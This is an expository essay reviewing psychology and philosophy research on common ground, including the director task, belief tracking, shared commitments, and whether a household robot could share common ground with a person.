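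Without any exchange, the partners could not repair misunderstandings, and many models came out wrong. With the worst set of recordings, the builder got all ten models wrong. Clark and Krych gave the same set to another person, who got nine wrong, so the fault was evidently in the instructions. The director who recorded them, like the others, had been free to study each model for as long as necessary before speaking. If people were good at predicting how a listener will interpret their words, these recordings should have been much better. Predicting how an unknown listener will respond next week is admittedly harder than following a partner across a table, and Clark and Krych note that professional writers learn to manage without immediate feedback. Even so, the directors' success in the other conditions seems to have depended heavily on evidence from the builder.

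When directors could see the work area, builders gave much of this evidence with their hands. They held up a block to ask whether it was the right one, or held it just above where they thought it belonged. Directors usually responded within a second, sometimes in the middle of a phrase. One director was saying "put it on the right hand half of the" when her partner held his block over the correct spot. She said "yes" 0.3 seconds later, then finished her sentence.

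Partners could also use the timing of a reply to work out what it referred to. In another pair, the builder held a block over one place and then moved it towards a second. The director said "yeah" just before the block reached the second place. The builder correctly took this to refer to the first place, and went back and attached the block there.

Clark and Krych conclude that people update common ground continuously, because both partners can see each move and are openly together. Lewis's shared basis would work in this way. But Clark and Krych's observations also fit a simpler account, in which a director compares the block with the model and says "yes" or "no" without estimating the builder's beliefs. The builders must have taken into account what the director could see, because they never held up blocks when the director could not see them. However, a barrier stood permanently across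 the table, so they could do this without keeping a running record of anyone's beliefs.

### Seeing the task and seeing that someone has understood

A camera can show a remote partner part of the workspace. In *Visual Information as a Conversational Resource in Collaborative Physical Tasks*, Kraut, Fussell and Siegel (2003) had students repair a bicycle, some alone and some with advice from a remote expert. Students with an expert averaged 7.5 minutes per task and did better work than students working alone, who averaged 16.5 minutes. Some of the students with an expert wore a head-mounted camera that showed the expert roughly what was in front of them. To the researchers' surprise, these pairs were no faster or more accurate than pairs who could only talk.

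The video did change how they talked. Workers described less of what they were doing, and experts gave more help without being asked. When a worker described the task, experts responded with help in 56% of cases with video and 42% without it. The experts with video may have reasoned that a worker who knew they could see the problem would mention it only to ask for help. Alternatively, workers with video may have left out routine reports, so a larger share of their remaining remarks concerned real difficulties. This second explanation does not require experts to think about what workers believed.

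In a second experiment, Kraut and colleagues added a condition in which the partners worked side by side. These pairs finished in about 9 minutes, while pairs with either video or sound alone took about 13. The camera followed the worker's head and often left out the part under discussion. One worker held up a damaged part and said "Look at this", and the helper replied "Look at what?" Pairs with video had to spend time working out what they could both see, and helpers still had no way to point. Working side by side gave partners more than a better view, so the four-minute difference cannot be attributed to the view alone.

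In *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks*, Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2013) tried to separate two benefits of a shared view. A shared view makes grounding easier, because a helper who sees a worker pick up the wrong piece can tell that the description failed. It also keeps the helper aware of the task's state. A helper who sees a piece in place knows to give the next instruction, even if nobody has misunderstood anything.

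The pairs worked in separate rooms with a sound link. The helper saw a finished four-piece puzzle and told the worker how to reproduce it on a screen from a set of eight pieces. Some puzzles used plain colours, and others used tartans that were hard to describe. Each of three experiments changed the helper's view of the worker's puzzle in a different way.

| What the researchers changed | Average time per puzzle |
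|---|---|
| Delay | Immediate view 51 seconds; three-second delay 69; no view 75 |
| Orientation | Same orientation for both partners 37 seconds; helper's view rotated 86 |
| Size | Whole work area 55 seconds; area of four pieces 59; area of one piece 68; no view 92 |

In the delay experiment, an immediate view cut the time pairs needed by about 30%, but a view delayed by three seconds cut it by only 7%, which was not statistically significant. Tartans normally slowed pairs down because the partners had to agree on what to call each piece. An immediate view almost eliminated this disadvantage.

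In the rotation experiment, Gergle and colleagues rotated the helper's view of the worker's puzzle and turned the helper's picture of the finished puzzle by the same angle. The helper could still check whether a piece was in the right place, but "left" no longer meant the same thing to both partners. Pairs took more than twice as long and used fewer phrases such as "to the right of". They did not talk more about the state of the task, which suggests rotation mainly made grounding harder.

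When the view was smaller, pairs instead made more remarks such as "ok, done", while their use of spatial phrases did not change significantly. A helper with a small view could see the piece under discussion but not how the whole puzzle was progressing. Gergle and colleagues concede that the small view may also have made it harder to agree on locations, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of task awareness.

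Partners can coordinate by responding to what they see. One helper with a rotated view watched a piece move and said "keep going" seven times until it was in place, rather than working out which way was left for the worker. A machine could do the same with a picture of the goal and no model of the worker's perspective.

The workers' behavior is better evidence that people take account of a partner's position. Workers reported more of their progress when the helper's view was small. They could see their own work area in every condition, so something about the helper's situation must have made the difference. The workers may have kept in mind what the helper could not see, but helpers with a small view also asked questions such as "you got it?", so workers may partly have been responding to prompts.

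### When only one partner sees a change

A shared view saves partners effort because they can say less. Bicycle workers with video described less of the task, and puzzle workers whose helpers had a large view typically placed their pieces without comment. Saying less becomes risky when something changes outside the view. The partner who made the change may not mention it, and the other may take the silence to mean that everything is as they last saw it, so what they treat as common ground is wrong.

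Partners who know that their view is limited can guard against mistakes. Directors behind the Lego barrier asked for descriptions and builders volunteered them, so the pairs stayed accurate. A puzzle helper with a small view asked the worker to move that view across the whole puzzle before approving the result. The person returning to the kitchen, however, has no warning that their view was limited.

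The bicycle worker who said "Look at this" wrongly assumed that the helper could see the part, but the helper's question immediately revealed the mistake. The delayed puzzle view is more like the kitchen case, because the helper was always looking at an arrangement that the worker might already have changed. In earlier work, Gergle and colleagues found that communication began to break down when the delay exceeded about 950 milliseconds. These results support premise 2 for tasks in which each instruction depends on the last action. They are weaker evidence that common ground needs constant attention when changes are rare or unimportant.

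These experiments also leave premise 3 open, because none of them compared a change that the partner had seen with one that the partner had missed. One remark from a Lego pair with a hidden work area shows why the comparison is needed. After checking where a block should go, the builder added that a green block was still not attached. He may have suspected that the director thought it was attached, or he may just have been reporting something that looked odd to him. The director said "yeah" and went on, so the reply doesn't show which explanation is right.

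An experimenter could apply Keysar's comparison here by making a block come loose in or out of the director's sight and counting how often builders mentioned it in each case.

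## Whether people track each other's beliefs as they collaborate

Human adults are the most favorable case for premise 3, the claim that maintaining common ground requires representing a partner's beliefs separately from the facts, because almost all of them can pass a false-belief test. If adults often work together successfully without using that ability, common ground cannot depend on their using it all the time. Psychologists have argued since the 1990s about how often adults use it.

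### The director task

Much of the argument concerns a game called the director task. Two people sit on opposite sides of an upright grid of boxes that hold everyday objects. One person, the director, has a picture of how the objects should be arranged and tells the other, the follower, what to move. A few boxes are closed on the director's side, so only the follower can see what is in them.

Suppose there are three candles, and the smallest is in one of these closed boxes. If the director asks for "the small candle", they must mean the medium-sized one, because it is the smaller of the two they can see. But the follower can also see the smallest candle, which fits the description best.

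Boaz Keysar's group first studied speakers. William Horton and Keysar (1996) asked people to describe an object, such as a triangle, to a partner who either could or could not see a second, smaller triangle. "The big triangle" is useful only to a partner who can see both. The experiment meets the requirement in *Unconfounding Common Ground* because the speaker always has the same information and only the partner's access to it varies. According to the University of Edinburgh's course page *Common ground*, speakers with unlimited time said "big" only when their partner could see the smaller triangle, but speakers under time pressure ignored what their partner could see. In a later experiment on the same page, offering speakers points or cash to keep the hidden object secret made them more likely to reveal it by saying "big".

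Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) studied listeners in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*. Twenty people played the follower while a camera tracked their eyes. The director was a research assistant with a script, though the followers thought he was another participant. They had swapped roles with him for a practice round, so they had seen the grid from his side. On half of the twelve critical trials, a closed box held an object that fitted the instruction, such as the smallest candle, and on the other half it held something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey.

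Followers reached for the hidden object on 23% of the trials in which it fitted the instruction, and never when it did not. They caught themselves in about a quarter of these cases and moved the object in the rest. Even when they chose correctly, they tended to look at the hidden object first. Its presence raised the median time to their final choice from 2.1 to 2.8 seconds.

A second experiment tested whether the followers had lost track of which boxes were closed. This time, 40 new followers hid the objects in the closed boxes themselves before the game began, and they still reached for those objects on 20% of trials.

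Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) had followers hide an object in a bag, so that the director could not know what it was. Followers tried to move the hidden object on 30% of critical trials, and 71% of them did so at least once in four attempts. In a second experiment, followers made the same kind of mistake even though they believed that the director was wrong about what the bag contained.

Keysar and colleagues concluded that listeners often start with the interpretation that fits their own view, then use what they know about the speaker to correct it. This saves effort, and a partner can usually correct any mistake that remains. But the followers did take some account of the director's view, since otherwise they would have moved the smallest candle nearly every time. In the second experiment, followers also looked more at the objects that both players could see during the five seconds before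 the critical instruction. Keysar and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether knowledge of the director's view only corrects a listener's first interpretation or also partly guides it.

### Whether the script causes the mistakes

Critics suspected that the instructions were unfair. Daphna Heller, Daniel Grodner and Michael Tanenhaus pointed out in 2008 that the hidden object often fitted the director's words better than the intended one. For example, the director might ask for the small candle when the hidden candle was the smallest.

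Hawkins and Goodman (2016), in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, add that a real director would rarely have chosen those words. A director who knows that some boxes are closed has a reason to be precise, in case one of them holds something similar. A follower who expects this precision will take "the tape" to mean the object that phrase fits best, which could be a hidden roll of sticky tape when the director means a cassette. Followers' mistakes could therefore result from reasoning about the director.

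To test this, Hawkins and Goodman ran the game online with pairs of volunteers who typed messages to each other. Directors had to send the original wording on critical trials in one experiment, but could write what they liked in the other.

| Experiment | Director's wording | Trials on which followers chose the hidden object |
|---|---|---|
| Keysar and colleagues, 20 followers | Scripted | 23% |
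| Keysar and colleagues, 40 followers who hid the objects | Scripted | 20% |
| Keysar, Lin and Barr | Scripted | 30% |
| Hawkins and Goodman, 14 pairs | Scripted | 43% |
| Hawkins and Goodman, 28 pairs | Free | 24% |

Letting directors choose their own words cut mistakes in the online game from 43% to 24%, still about as high as in Keysar's original laboratory version. However, 16 of the 27 remaining mistakes involved two sets of objects, a pair of hairbrushes and a pair of erasers. Directors often wrote "hair brush", which described both brushes equally well. On the other six sets, followers chose wrongly in only 11 of 81 trials. Twenty judges rated how well each description fitted each object, and across both experiments, followers made more mistakes when the description fitted the hidden object.

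These results support the complaint about wording more strongly than they support Hawkins and Goodman's explanation. "Cassette tape" rules out sticky tape even for a follower who never thinks about the director, so more precise wording should help any listener. The directors' wording is more revealing, because they could not see the hidden objects, yet they wrote things like "the red airplane" when they could see only one plane. People often mention colour unnecessarily, so this alone does not show that they were allowing for the closed boxes. *The division of labor in communication* (2018, final version 2021), a longer paper by Hawkins, Goodman and Hyowon Gweon, tested this by comparing grids with and without closed boxes. Directors gave more informative descriptions when there were boxes they could not see into.

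### Using a partner's view from the start

Joy Hanna, Michael Tanenhaus and John Trueswell (2003) tested whether the speaker's view affects where listeners look first or only helps them correct mistakes later. Listeners followed instructions to place shapes on a board. Sometimes two identical shapes fitted the instruction equally well, but the speaker knew about only one of them. Listeners were more likely to look at the shape that the speaker also knew about, and this preference appeared early. The shape that only they knew about still distracted them somewhat.

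In their second experiment, the director was sometimes misinformed about the objects on display. Followers still identified the right object quickly, which suggests that they interpreted the words according to the director's false belief. Followers in the bag experiment also knew about a false belief, but often failed to take it into account. Adults can evidently use such knowledge within moments, but they don't always do so when there is a tempting alternative.

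Heller and colleagues made the timing clearer with instructions such as "pick up the big duck". The display contained a big duck, a small duck, a big box and a small box. When everyone could see all four, "big" alone could refer to the duck or the box. When the small box was hidden from the speaker, "big" pointed to the duck, because a speaker who sees only one box has no reason to call it big. In that case, followers began to favour the big duck before they heard the noun.

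Sarah Brown-Schmidt and colleagues (2008) studied questions in unscripted conversation. Someone who asks "What's above the cow with shoes?" probably wants to know about something they cannot see. Listeners quickly looked at objects that only they could see. Ignoring objects hidden from the asker would have led them to look at the wrong ones, so they must have distinguished private from shared information and used the distinction differently for questions. Brown-Schmidt later argued that common ground comes in degrees, depending on how good the evidence is that a partner has taken something in.

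According to a summary by Ryskin and colleagues (2014), adults are overwhelmingly sensitive to a partner's perspective, but their own perspective still interferes. How much they take the partner's perspective into account depends partly on their working memory and their ability to suppress a distracting response.

One way to accommodate both findings is to suppose that listeners weigh the two perspectives at the same time. Heller, Parisien and Stevenson developed a model of this kind in 2016. In a simplified form, the probability that a listener takes some words to refer to a given object is

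P(object) = w × P(object, given what both can see) + (1 − w) × P(object, given what the listener can see)

where w is the weight on the shared view. Suppose w is 0.7. For "the small candle", the shared view points to the medium-sized candle and the listener's own view to the smallest, so the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. After hearing only "the big…", the shared view points to the duck, while the listener's own view is split equally between duck and box. The probability of the duck is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85. The same listener can therefore be badly distracted by Keysar's candle and do well with Heller's duck, without first interpreting the words egocentrically and then correcting the result.

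Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman suggest that people adjust how much weight they give a partner's perspective. Taking another person's perspective requires effort, so a listener can do less of it if the speaker is likely to be careful. When scripted directors were less helpful than expected, followers made fewer mistakes as the game went on, so they could apparently have done better at the start.

This simple model does not cover the kitchen case. In the candle problem, the follower can reach the right answer by ruling out a hidden object. But when someone wrongly thinks that a mug is on the shelf, ruling out the dishwasher does not give the listener a set of possibilities in which the mug is on the shelf. The listener needs a third set, which matches neither their own view nor what both people can see.

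### Tracking beliefs or ignoring boxes

Even perfect performance in the usual director task may be weak evidence that followers attribute beliefs to the director. A follower could decide at the start never to touch anything in a closed box, then follow that rule without considering the director's perspective again.

Attempts to separate the two strategies have produced conflicting results. In a computer version with a pictured director, Ian Apperly and colleagues found that adults made more mistakes when they had to allow for the director's view than when they followed an arbitrary rule to ignore certain boxes, which suggested that taking the director's view was harder. Santiesteban and colleagues then replaced the director with a picture of a camera, and people did about equally well with either. They concluded that people worked out which objects faced which way without needing to consider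 a mind. Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *The director task*, objects that the pictured person had no more of a mind than the camera did, so neither version tests how people treat a real partner.

She therefore had 21 pairs of students play on two computers. Each student saw a grid of four cells, one of them grey. Both understood that the follower could see an object in the grey cell while the director's grey cell was empty. In the second half, Rubio-Fernández secretly moved the grey cell in the director's display, so the director could now see the object that the follower took to be private. A director who saw both a blue and an orange fish would ask for "the orange fish". The follower thought the director could see only one fish, and so had a reason to wonder why the director had added "orange".

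All the followers clicked on the right objects. Afterwards, 16 of the 21 said they had suspected the director could see into the grey cell, and gave examples. Four had noticed nothing odd and said they had tried to ignore the grey cell. The last follower thought the director was just being helpful. On the usual measures, the four who tried to ignore the grey cell would have looked like excellent perspective-takers.

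The followers gave these reports after the game, on a questionnaire that asked about their suspicions, so some may have worked out the explanation only then. But a person who had merely been avoiding a grey square would have had little reason to find "orange" strange. Most of these followers seem to have estimated what the director knew, and to have revised that estimate when the director's words did not fit it.

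### Coordination through priming

Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod (2004) argue that people can usually converse without such an estimate. In their theory of interactive alignment, partners come to understand a situation in similar ways largely through priming, the tendency for something recently heard or said to come to mind again. According to the Edinburgh page, speakers tend to reuse grammatical constructions they have just heard from a partner, so someone who has heard "John was handed a book" is more likely to produce another passive sentence. Using similar words and grammar then helps partners align their "situation models", or mental pictures of what they are discussing.

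This could explain much of people's efficiency when they describe the same tangrams repeatedly, even if neither partner consults a record of what the other knows. It is less able to explain what happens when one partner misses a change. Suppose Priya takes the robot's place in the mug example and Tom is the person who was at the door. They use the same word for the same object but have different beliefs about the kitchen, and priming doesn't reveal the difference. Because Priya interprets Tom using her own situation model, the theory predicts that she will make the same mistake as the robot with a single record.

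Tom's puzzled look at the shelf may then start a repair. Pickering and Garrod expect partners to reason explicitly about each other's beliefs only when simpler kinds of repair have failed, so in their theory belief attribution is unusual but sometimes necessary.

### Ordinary memory

Priya has a better chance under Horton and Gerrig's memory account, in which a partner's presence acts as a reminder. The Edinburgh course's *Common ground* pages describe experiments in which Horton found that speakers retrieved a word more easily with a partner they associated with it. The effect extended to broader associations, such as between one partner and musical instruments in general. Horton and Spieler (2007) found that younger adults gave shorter descriptions to a familiar partner than to a new one, while older adults did not. The difference would be explained if older adults were worse at retrieving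 memories about particular partners.

Tom's return might remind Priya that the mug was on the shelf when they last saw it together. If she also remembers moving it alone, the two memories conflict and she may warn him. On this account, her success depends on the strength of these associations, not directly on what Tom believes. If he was in the room but looking the other way when she moved the mug, she may remember him being there for the move and fail to warn him. An experiment could therefore distinguish memory cues from belief tracking by comparing an inattentive partner with an absent one.

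People also search their memories deliberately. In a collection of recorded phone calls, one caller mentions a friend who is a Marine pilot, then adds, "I'm trying to think if you had ever met this guy." Supporters of the memory account regard such searches as exceptions, because remembering a shared experience is usually enough.

### A fast system beside a slow one

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill (2009) proposed that people have a quick way of handling simple beliefs, which might make Priya's problem easier still. On their theory, people use a fast system to track where someone last encountered an object and to predict that the person will act as though it is still there. They can reason about beliefs of any kind with a slower system, but this demands attention and memory.

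The fast system should therefore handle the missing mug, so Priya would expect Tom to go to the shelf even if she never put the thought "Tom believes that the mug is on the shelf" into words. The system should fail if Tom were wrong about which mug he was looking at, because it records relations between people, objects and places, not the different ways someone can think of one object. Researchers tested this prediction with three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults. The participants' eye movements showed that they did not allow for a false belief about an object's identity when anticipating an actor's behaviour, though their considered answers were much more flexible.

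This is more a low-effort form of belief tracking than an alternative to it. The fast system would need the kind of information in the right-hand column of the table of the mug's locations, which shows where the robot takes the person to think the mug is. If people have such a system, defenders of premise 3 can accept that people rarely reason elaborately about each other's beliefs and still maintain that they always keep a simple record of them.

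The evidence for automatic tracking is weaker than it once appeared. In an experiment by Kovács, Téglás and Endress (2010), adults had to press a key if they saw a ball behind a screen. They were faster when a cartoon character believed the ball was there, even though the character's belief was irrelevant to the task. Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *A Second Look at Automatic Theory of Mind*, reproduced the pattern but traced it to the timing of a key press that checked whether participants were paying attention. Other results are harder to dismiss. People told to follow only the location of a ball still looked longer at an empty box if a character wrongly believed the ball was inside.

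Researchers have also used the sandbox task, a false-belief test in which an object moves from one point to another within a single long container. Participants mark where a character will look for the object, and an answer shifted towards its true location suggests that their own knowledge influenced them. Samuel, Legg and colleagues, in *The unreliability of egocentric bias across self–other and memory–belief distinctions* (2018), found no greater shift when adults reasoned about another person than when they recalled the object's first location. A mistake about someone else's belief may therefore be an ordinary memory error.

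A series of experiments from 2024 tested whether another person's belief about an object's location affects where participants themselves search for it. Their searches drifted towards the object's first location when the other person falsely believed it was still there, but not when that person knew it had been moved. In a larger experiment, participants did not see where the object had gone, which should have made them more open to influence, but the drift disappeared. The researchers interpreted the results as a whole as favouring the view that adults represent other people's beliefs, but the inconsistent pattern is weak evidence for a strong automatic effect on action.

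### When people turn to beliefs

People do not seem to track each other's beliefs constantly and without effort. Horton and Keysar's speakers disregarded what their partners could see when they had a deadline. Who gives the instructions also seems to matter. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues found in 2010 that followers made more egocentric mistakes when the director was a friend than when the director was a stranger. People may relax with a friend because they assume that the two of them see things alike, which is a poor assumption in a long collaboration where one partner keeps missing changes.

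The evidence that people attribute beliefs on demand is stronger. Rubio-Fernández's followers questioned what the director knew after hearing an unnecessary word, and Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman's followers improved after discovering that their director was vague. Both findings fit Rubio-Fernandez and Harris's view that the situation affects which mechanism people use. How much the fast system does in the background remains uncertain, especially because the usual director task never tests it on a changing scene. The closed boxes are never opened during the task, so followers do not have to remember who saw what.

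Belief attribution on demand also needs a trigger. An odd word can provide one, but "I'll get the mug" sounds normal to Priya, who knows the mug is in the dishwasher. If she waits for a sign of trouble, she will think about Tom's belief only after he has gone to the shelf. That delay hardly matters for a mug, but it would matter if she had moved a hot pan to where he was about to put his hand.

For partners who do not announce every change, premise 3 is therefore more plausible as a claim about what they must be able to do than about what they do all the time. To prevent a mistake after Tom misses a change, Priya has to anticipate what he will do, and the most general way is to work out what he believes. She only needs to remember, when he says he is going for the mug, that he was at the door when she moved it, and she can do that without having kept a running estimate of his beliefs.

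## Whether common ground needs beliefs, and whether a machine can share it

The argument for belief tracking depends on the premise that common ground consists of something like beliefs, but some philosophers hold that it consists of public commitments. If they are right, a robot might maintain common ground by recording what each partner has publicly committed to, without estimating what anyone thinks. Common ground also has to be mutual. If a machine cannot share it, even perfect estimates of a person's beliefs would not give the two of them common ground.

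### Keeping score

Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compares conversation to baseball. He uses "score" for seven numbers, including each team's runs, the inning, strikes and outs. The players' actions change the score according to rules, and the score determines what they may do next. A conversation also has a score, which philosophers now often call the conversational scoreboard. It includes what the partners take for granted, what they are permitted to do and which objects are most prominent. "The cat" can refer to a cat dashing about the room because that cat is the most prominent one.

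Unlike the score in baseball, the score in a conversation tends to adjust to make what someone says acceptable, which Lewis calls accommodation. A batter who walks to first base after three balls instead of four has broken the rules, and the count stays at three. In a conversation, "All Fred's children are asleep" requires the partners to take it for granted that Fred has children. If they were not already doing so, they start when they hear the sentence, unless somebody objects.

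Suppose the person in the kitchen had said "I'll get the mug off the shelf." This assumes that the mug is on the shelf, and if the robot stayed silent, that assumption would become part of the score. A robot that checked every such assumption against its own record of the room would find the conflict and object, without estimating anyone's beliefs. But the person said only "I'll get the mug", which assumes nothing about the shelf, so the check would find nothing wrong.

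### Communication as sharing commitments

Bart Geurts (2019) argues that people communicate mainly to negotiate commitments. Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, calls the opposing view intentionalism. It holds that a speech act consists in acting with an intention to affect the hearer in some way. When Fred promises Wilma that he will do the dishes, she can infer that he intends to do them. But the promise also makes him responsible for doing them, and Geurts points out in *Normative evolutionary pragmatics* that responsibility is not a psychological state.

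Let C(x, y, p) mean that x is committed to y to the truth of p. Geurts also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on common ground, which uses this relation to define common ground:

- Sharing: x and y share a commitment to p if C(x, y, p) and C(y, x, p).
- Acceptance: if C(x, y, p), then C(y, x, C(x, y, p)). In other words, x cannot be committed to y unless y accepts that x is.

If the robot says that the mug is in the dishwasher and the person agrees, they share a commitment to its being there. By the acceptance principle, each is also committed to the claim that the other is committed. The principle applies to these new commitments too, and so on without end. Shared commitment therefore has the same endless levels that cause trouble for definitions based on belief. They cause less trouble here because people can have commitments they have never thought about, such as those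 in a lease they signed without reading every clause.

A record of commitments captures some things that a record of beliefs would miss. If the person replies "Are you sure? I've just emptied it", they acknowledge the robot's claim but do not commit to it, so the robot should keep the claim as its own and not mark it "common". The record would also cover what partners accept, in Stalnaker's sense, without believing it, such as the six guests in the table-laying example. Once the robot has accepted "I'll get the mug", it can leave that job to the person. In *On Commitments and Other Uncertainty Reduction Tools*, Michael and Pacherie examine the proposal that reducing uncertainty in this way is a central function of commitments in joint action.

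Geurts's account may also help explain how young children start to communicate. This would be hard to explain if conversation required people to reason about what others think they think, because young children do not seem capable of such reasoning. Rakoczy and Behne (2019), in *Commitment sharing as crucial step toward a developmentally plausible speech act theory*, welcome the proposal for this reason. But many children who can already talk still fail the false-belief test, so being able to converse may not be enough to foresee that someone will look on the wrong shelf.

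### A change that nobody mentioned

Nobody in the kitchen said where the mug was, so a robot that records only spoken commitments has no entry to correct when it moves the mug. On Lewis's scoreboard, conspicuous events at the scene of a conversation can also change the score. When the person and the robot look at the mug together, the fact that it is on the shelf can become part of the score even if neither mentions it. If the robot then moves the mug without the person seeing, its own record changes but the score does not, which gives the robot a reason to tell the person.

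The table compares three robots that rely on different records. In every row, the robot moves the mug to the dishwasher while the person is out. The person then returns and says "I'll get the mug."

| What else happened | Spoken commitments only | Score including events both openly saw | Accurate estimate of the person's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| They had agreed aloud that the mug was on the shelf | Warns | Warns | Warns |
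| They had looked at it together without mentioning it | Stays silent | Warns | Warns |
| The person had put it on the shelf before the robot came in | Stays silent | Stays silent | Warns |
| They had looked at it together, but a housemate has since told the person about the move | Stays silent | Warns needlessly | Stays silent |

The last two rows are difficult for the scoreboard because, as the encyclopedia entry acknowledges, people take many things to be true without having committed themselves to anyone about them. The person goes to the shelf because of what they believe, whether or not they have made that belief public. To get these cases right, the robot has to work out what the person probably learned or assumed while it was away.

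A defender of belief tracking can also question how the scoreboard robot succeeds in the second row. To know that the move did not change the score, the robot had to judge whether the person was watching, which is a large part of belief tracking. It also had to assume that the person would act on what was in the score. Its prediction depends on the person believing what they are committed to. According to the entry, people normally do, though liars are an exception.

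An advocate of commitments can reply that one public record is still much simpler than a model of someone's mind, and is enough when partners have openly agreed on where things are. That seems right, and it weakens premise 3, the claim that maintaining common ground requires separate estimates of a partner's beliefs. The premise is more plausible for beliefs that people form in private.

Geurts's entry treats belief-based and commitment-based accounts as complementary. *Scorekeeping* (Antonsen, 2018) models an assertion as both a proposal to add to the common ground and a commitment by the speaker. A robot could combine the two by tracking commitments most of the time and estimating its partner's beliefs only when the partner may have missed something or learned something privately.

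### Whether the robot must have beliefs

A robot might keep excellent records and still share no common ground with the person. On the most demanding view, it would need beliefs of its own, and perhaps much more. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes William Clancey's argument that true collaboration requires a kind of consciousness that allows an agent to have personal projects, beyond the tasks someone gives it. Clancey prefers to call present machines "assistants".

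If this is also the standard for common ground, and the robot does not meet it, the original argument needs rewording. A person and a robot can evidently tidy a kitchen together, so premise 1, that partners need common ground to coordinate, would be false of them. Tracking the person's beliefs could still be worthwhile, because the person could go to the wrong place for the mug, but the robot would be doing it to prevent mistakes, not to maintain common ground.

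Philosophers disagree about what a belief is. The encyclopedia entry lists mental representations, physical states, functional states and dispositions to behave as candidates, as well as the view that there are no beliefs at all. Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) offers a standard that a machine could meet. Taking the intentional stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. People do this when they play against a chess program, because asking what it is trying to achieve is far easier than studying its code. Dennett holds that if this strategy predicts something's behaviour reliably and in many situations, that thing really has beliefs.

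Lewis similarly defines the conversational scoreboard as whatever best fills the role of changing as the score should, without trying to say which mental representations make it up. He was writing about people, but a robot's database might fill much the same role.

By this standard, the robot with two entries for the mug is a plausible candidate. Anyone who treats it as believing that the mug is in the dishwasher, and that the person thinks otherwise, can predict that it will speak up. If such predictions succeed across enough situations, the robot can share common ground and the argument applies to it unchanged. But they might fail. A robot that simply announces every change would seem to have the same beliefs until someone tested it on the case of the talkative housemate. Deciding whether a particular machine qualifies therefore depends partly on experiments, and a machine may qualify only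 to some degree.

### Robots as depictions

Perhaps the person only acts as if the robot were a partner. To explain why people chat with robots they know are machines, Clark and Fischer (2023) argue in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* that people treat a social robot much as they treat a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. Someone looking at Michelangelo's *David* can think of it as a block of marble, a statue of a man or David preparing to fight Goliath. Similarly, Honda's humanoid robot Asimo is a piece of machinery, a humanlike figure and a character who likes to kick a ball. People pretend to interact with the character while remaining aware of the machine.

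This would explain why people switch so quickly between the two attitudes. In one recorded encounter, a robot serving water to three Danish adults said "Cheers!" in English. One of them raised her glass and answered "Cheers", then began talking to her companions in Danish while still looking at the robot. Clark and Fischer remark that this would be very impolite in front of a person.

Some people do not play along at all. In a study of 9- to 15-year-olds, 97% returned a robot's greeting, compared with 78% of people in the lobby of a Danish concert hall and 40% in a laboratory study of a robotic wheelchair. About half the people who typed to a robot receptionist began with a greeting, and they were more polite and more inclined to small talk than those who went straight to their question. These figures count against the theory that people automatically respond socially to machines. They are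 weaker evidence for pretence, because people may return a greeting out of habit, and the studies differed in their robots, settings and participants.

The common-ground entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science proposes that people try to establish common ground with an artificial agent in keeping with the pretence that the agent is real but unusual. A chatbot has no childhood or home town and belongs to no profession or other community. A physicist who meets another physicist can assume that they both know about quarks, but would wonder whether that assumption was safe with a chatbot. The chatbot may turn out to know the subject well, but the physicist would be unsure beforehand whether to assume so.

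Clark and Fischer's article drew many published replies. Some commentators objected that people who are absorbed in an interaction treat the robot itself as an agent. Others argued that more general mental processes explain the same behaviour, so a special process for handling depictions is unnecessary. *Who's there* accepts that interactions with robots involve depiction but argues that all social interaction does, because people also have limited social abilities and depict social roles to each other. If so, depiction alone is not evidence that a robot is less of a partner than a human waiter, who also depicts a role.

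The mug is real even if the person is only pretending that the robot is a partner. Clark and Fischer point out that a depicted character can do real things with real objects, as when Asimo kicks a real ball. The person will still walk to the shelf and find no mug there, so the robot has the same reason to anticipate the mistake.

People may interpret the robot's silence differently. Someone who plays along may assume that the robot would have objected if the mug had moved, while someone who treats it as an appliance may read nothing into its silence. A robot that estimates what people think it knows would need to allow for this difference, but only experiments on how people perceive such agents can establish how large it is.

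### What joint work demands of each party

Klein and colleagues concentrate on what the parties to a joint activity must do, extending Herbert Clark's account of conversation to relay races, traffic and football coaching. They say the parties must intend to work together, and what each does must depend on what the other does. The parties must also have enough common ground and be able to predict each other and redirect each other when circumstances change.

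All this depends on what Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to support the joint work. Each party gives up some short-term goals, tries to detect and repair losses of common ground, and tells the others before dropping out. For example, if Bob follows Alice's car home from a party because he does not know the way, Alice has to drive more slowly than usual and avoid leaving him behind at traffic lights. If someone else made the arrangement and Bob is unsure whether Alice agreed to it, he may see her turn down several side streets, decide that she is lost and stop following her.

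Teams also support common ground by telling each other about changes that happened out of view. The commitment theorist can use this as another way to explain the mug case. By joining in the tidying, the robot has committed itself to reporting whatever it moves while the person is away, and it can do so without estimating the person's beliefs. But Klein and colleagues warn against sending too many minor messages, and they report that people usually remove alarms that sound whenever an automatic system is active. For its reports to be useful, the robot has to choose which changes to report, and what the person already knows is an obvious consideration.

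Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into the Basic Compact. At best, they thought, future agents might take part as a young child does, interpreting words too literally and missing much of what matters. Their example was a navigation service that could find the shortest route but not the least confusing one, which depends on what the driver already knows. The example is now dated, because a language model can ask the driver about familiar landmarks, but the agent still has to use the answer and notice if the driver gets lost anyway.

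They sympathise with Clancey's doubts but keep the word "teamwork" because the idea may help designers to prevent unpleasant surprises. A machine can cause such surprises for reasons that have little to do with whether it has a mind. In a flight-simulator study they describe, pilots entered altitude limits for a landing and then had to change runways. The automatic system accepted the new runway and deleted the limits, and the only sign was the disappearance of two indications from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the other 14 could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits. A human colleague would have known that the limits still applied, but a designer could fix the problem by making the system keep them or at least announce that it had deleted them.

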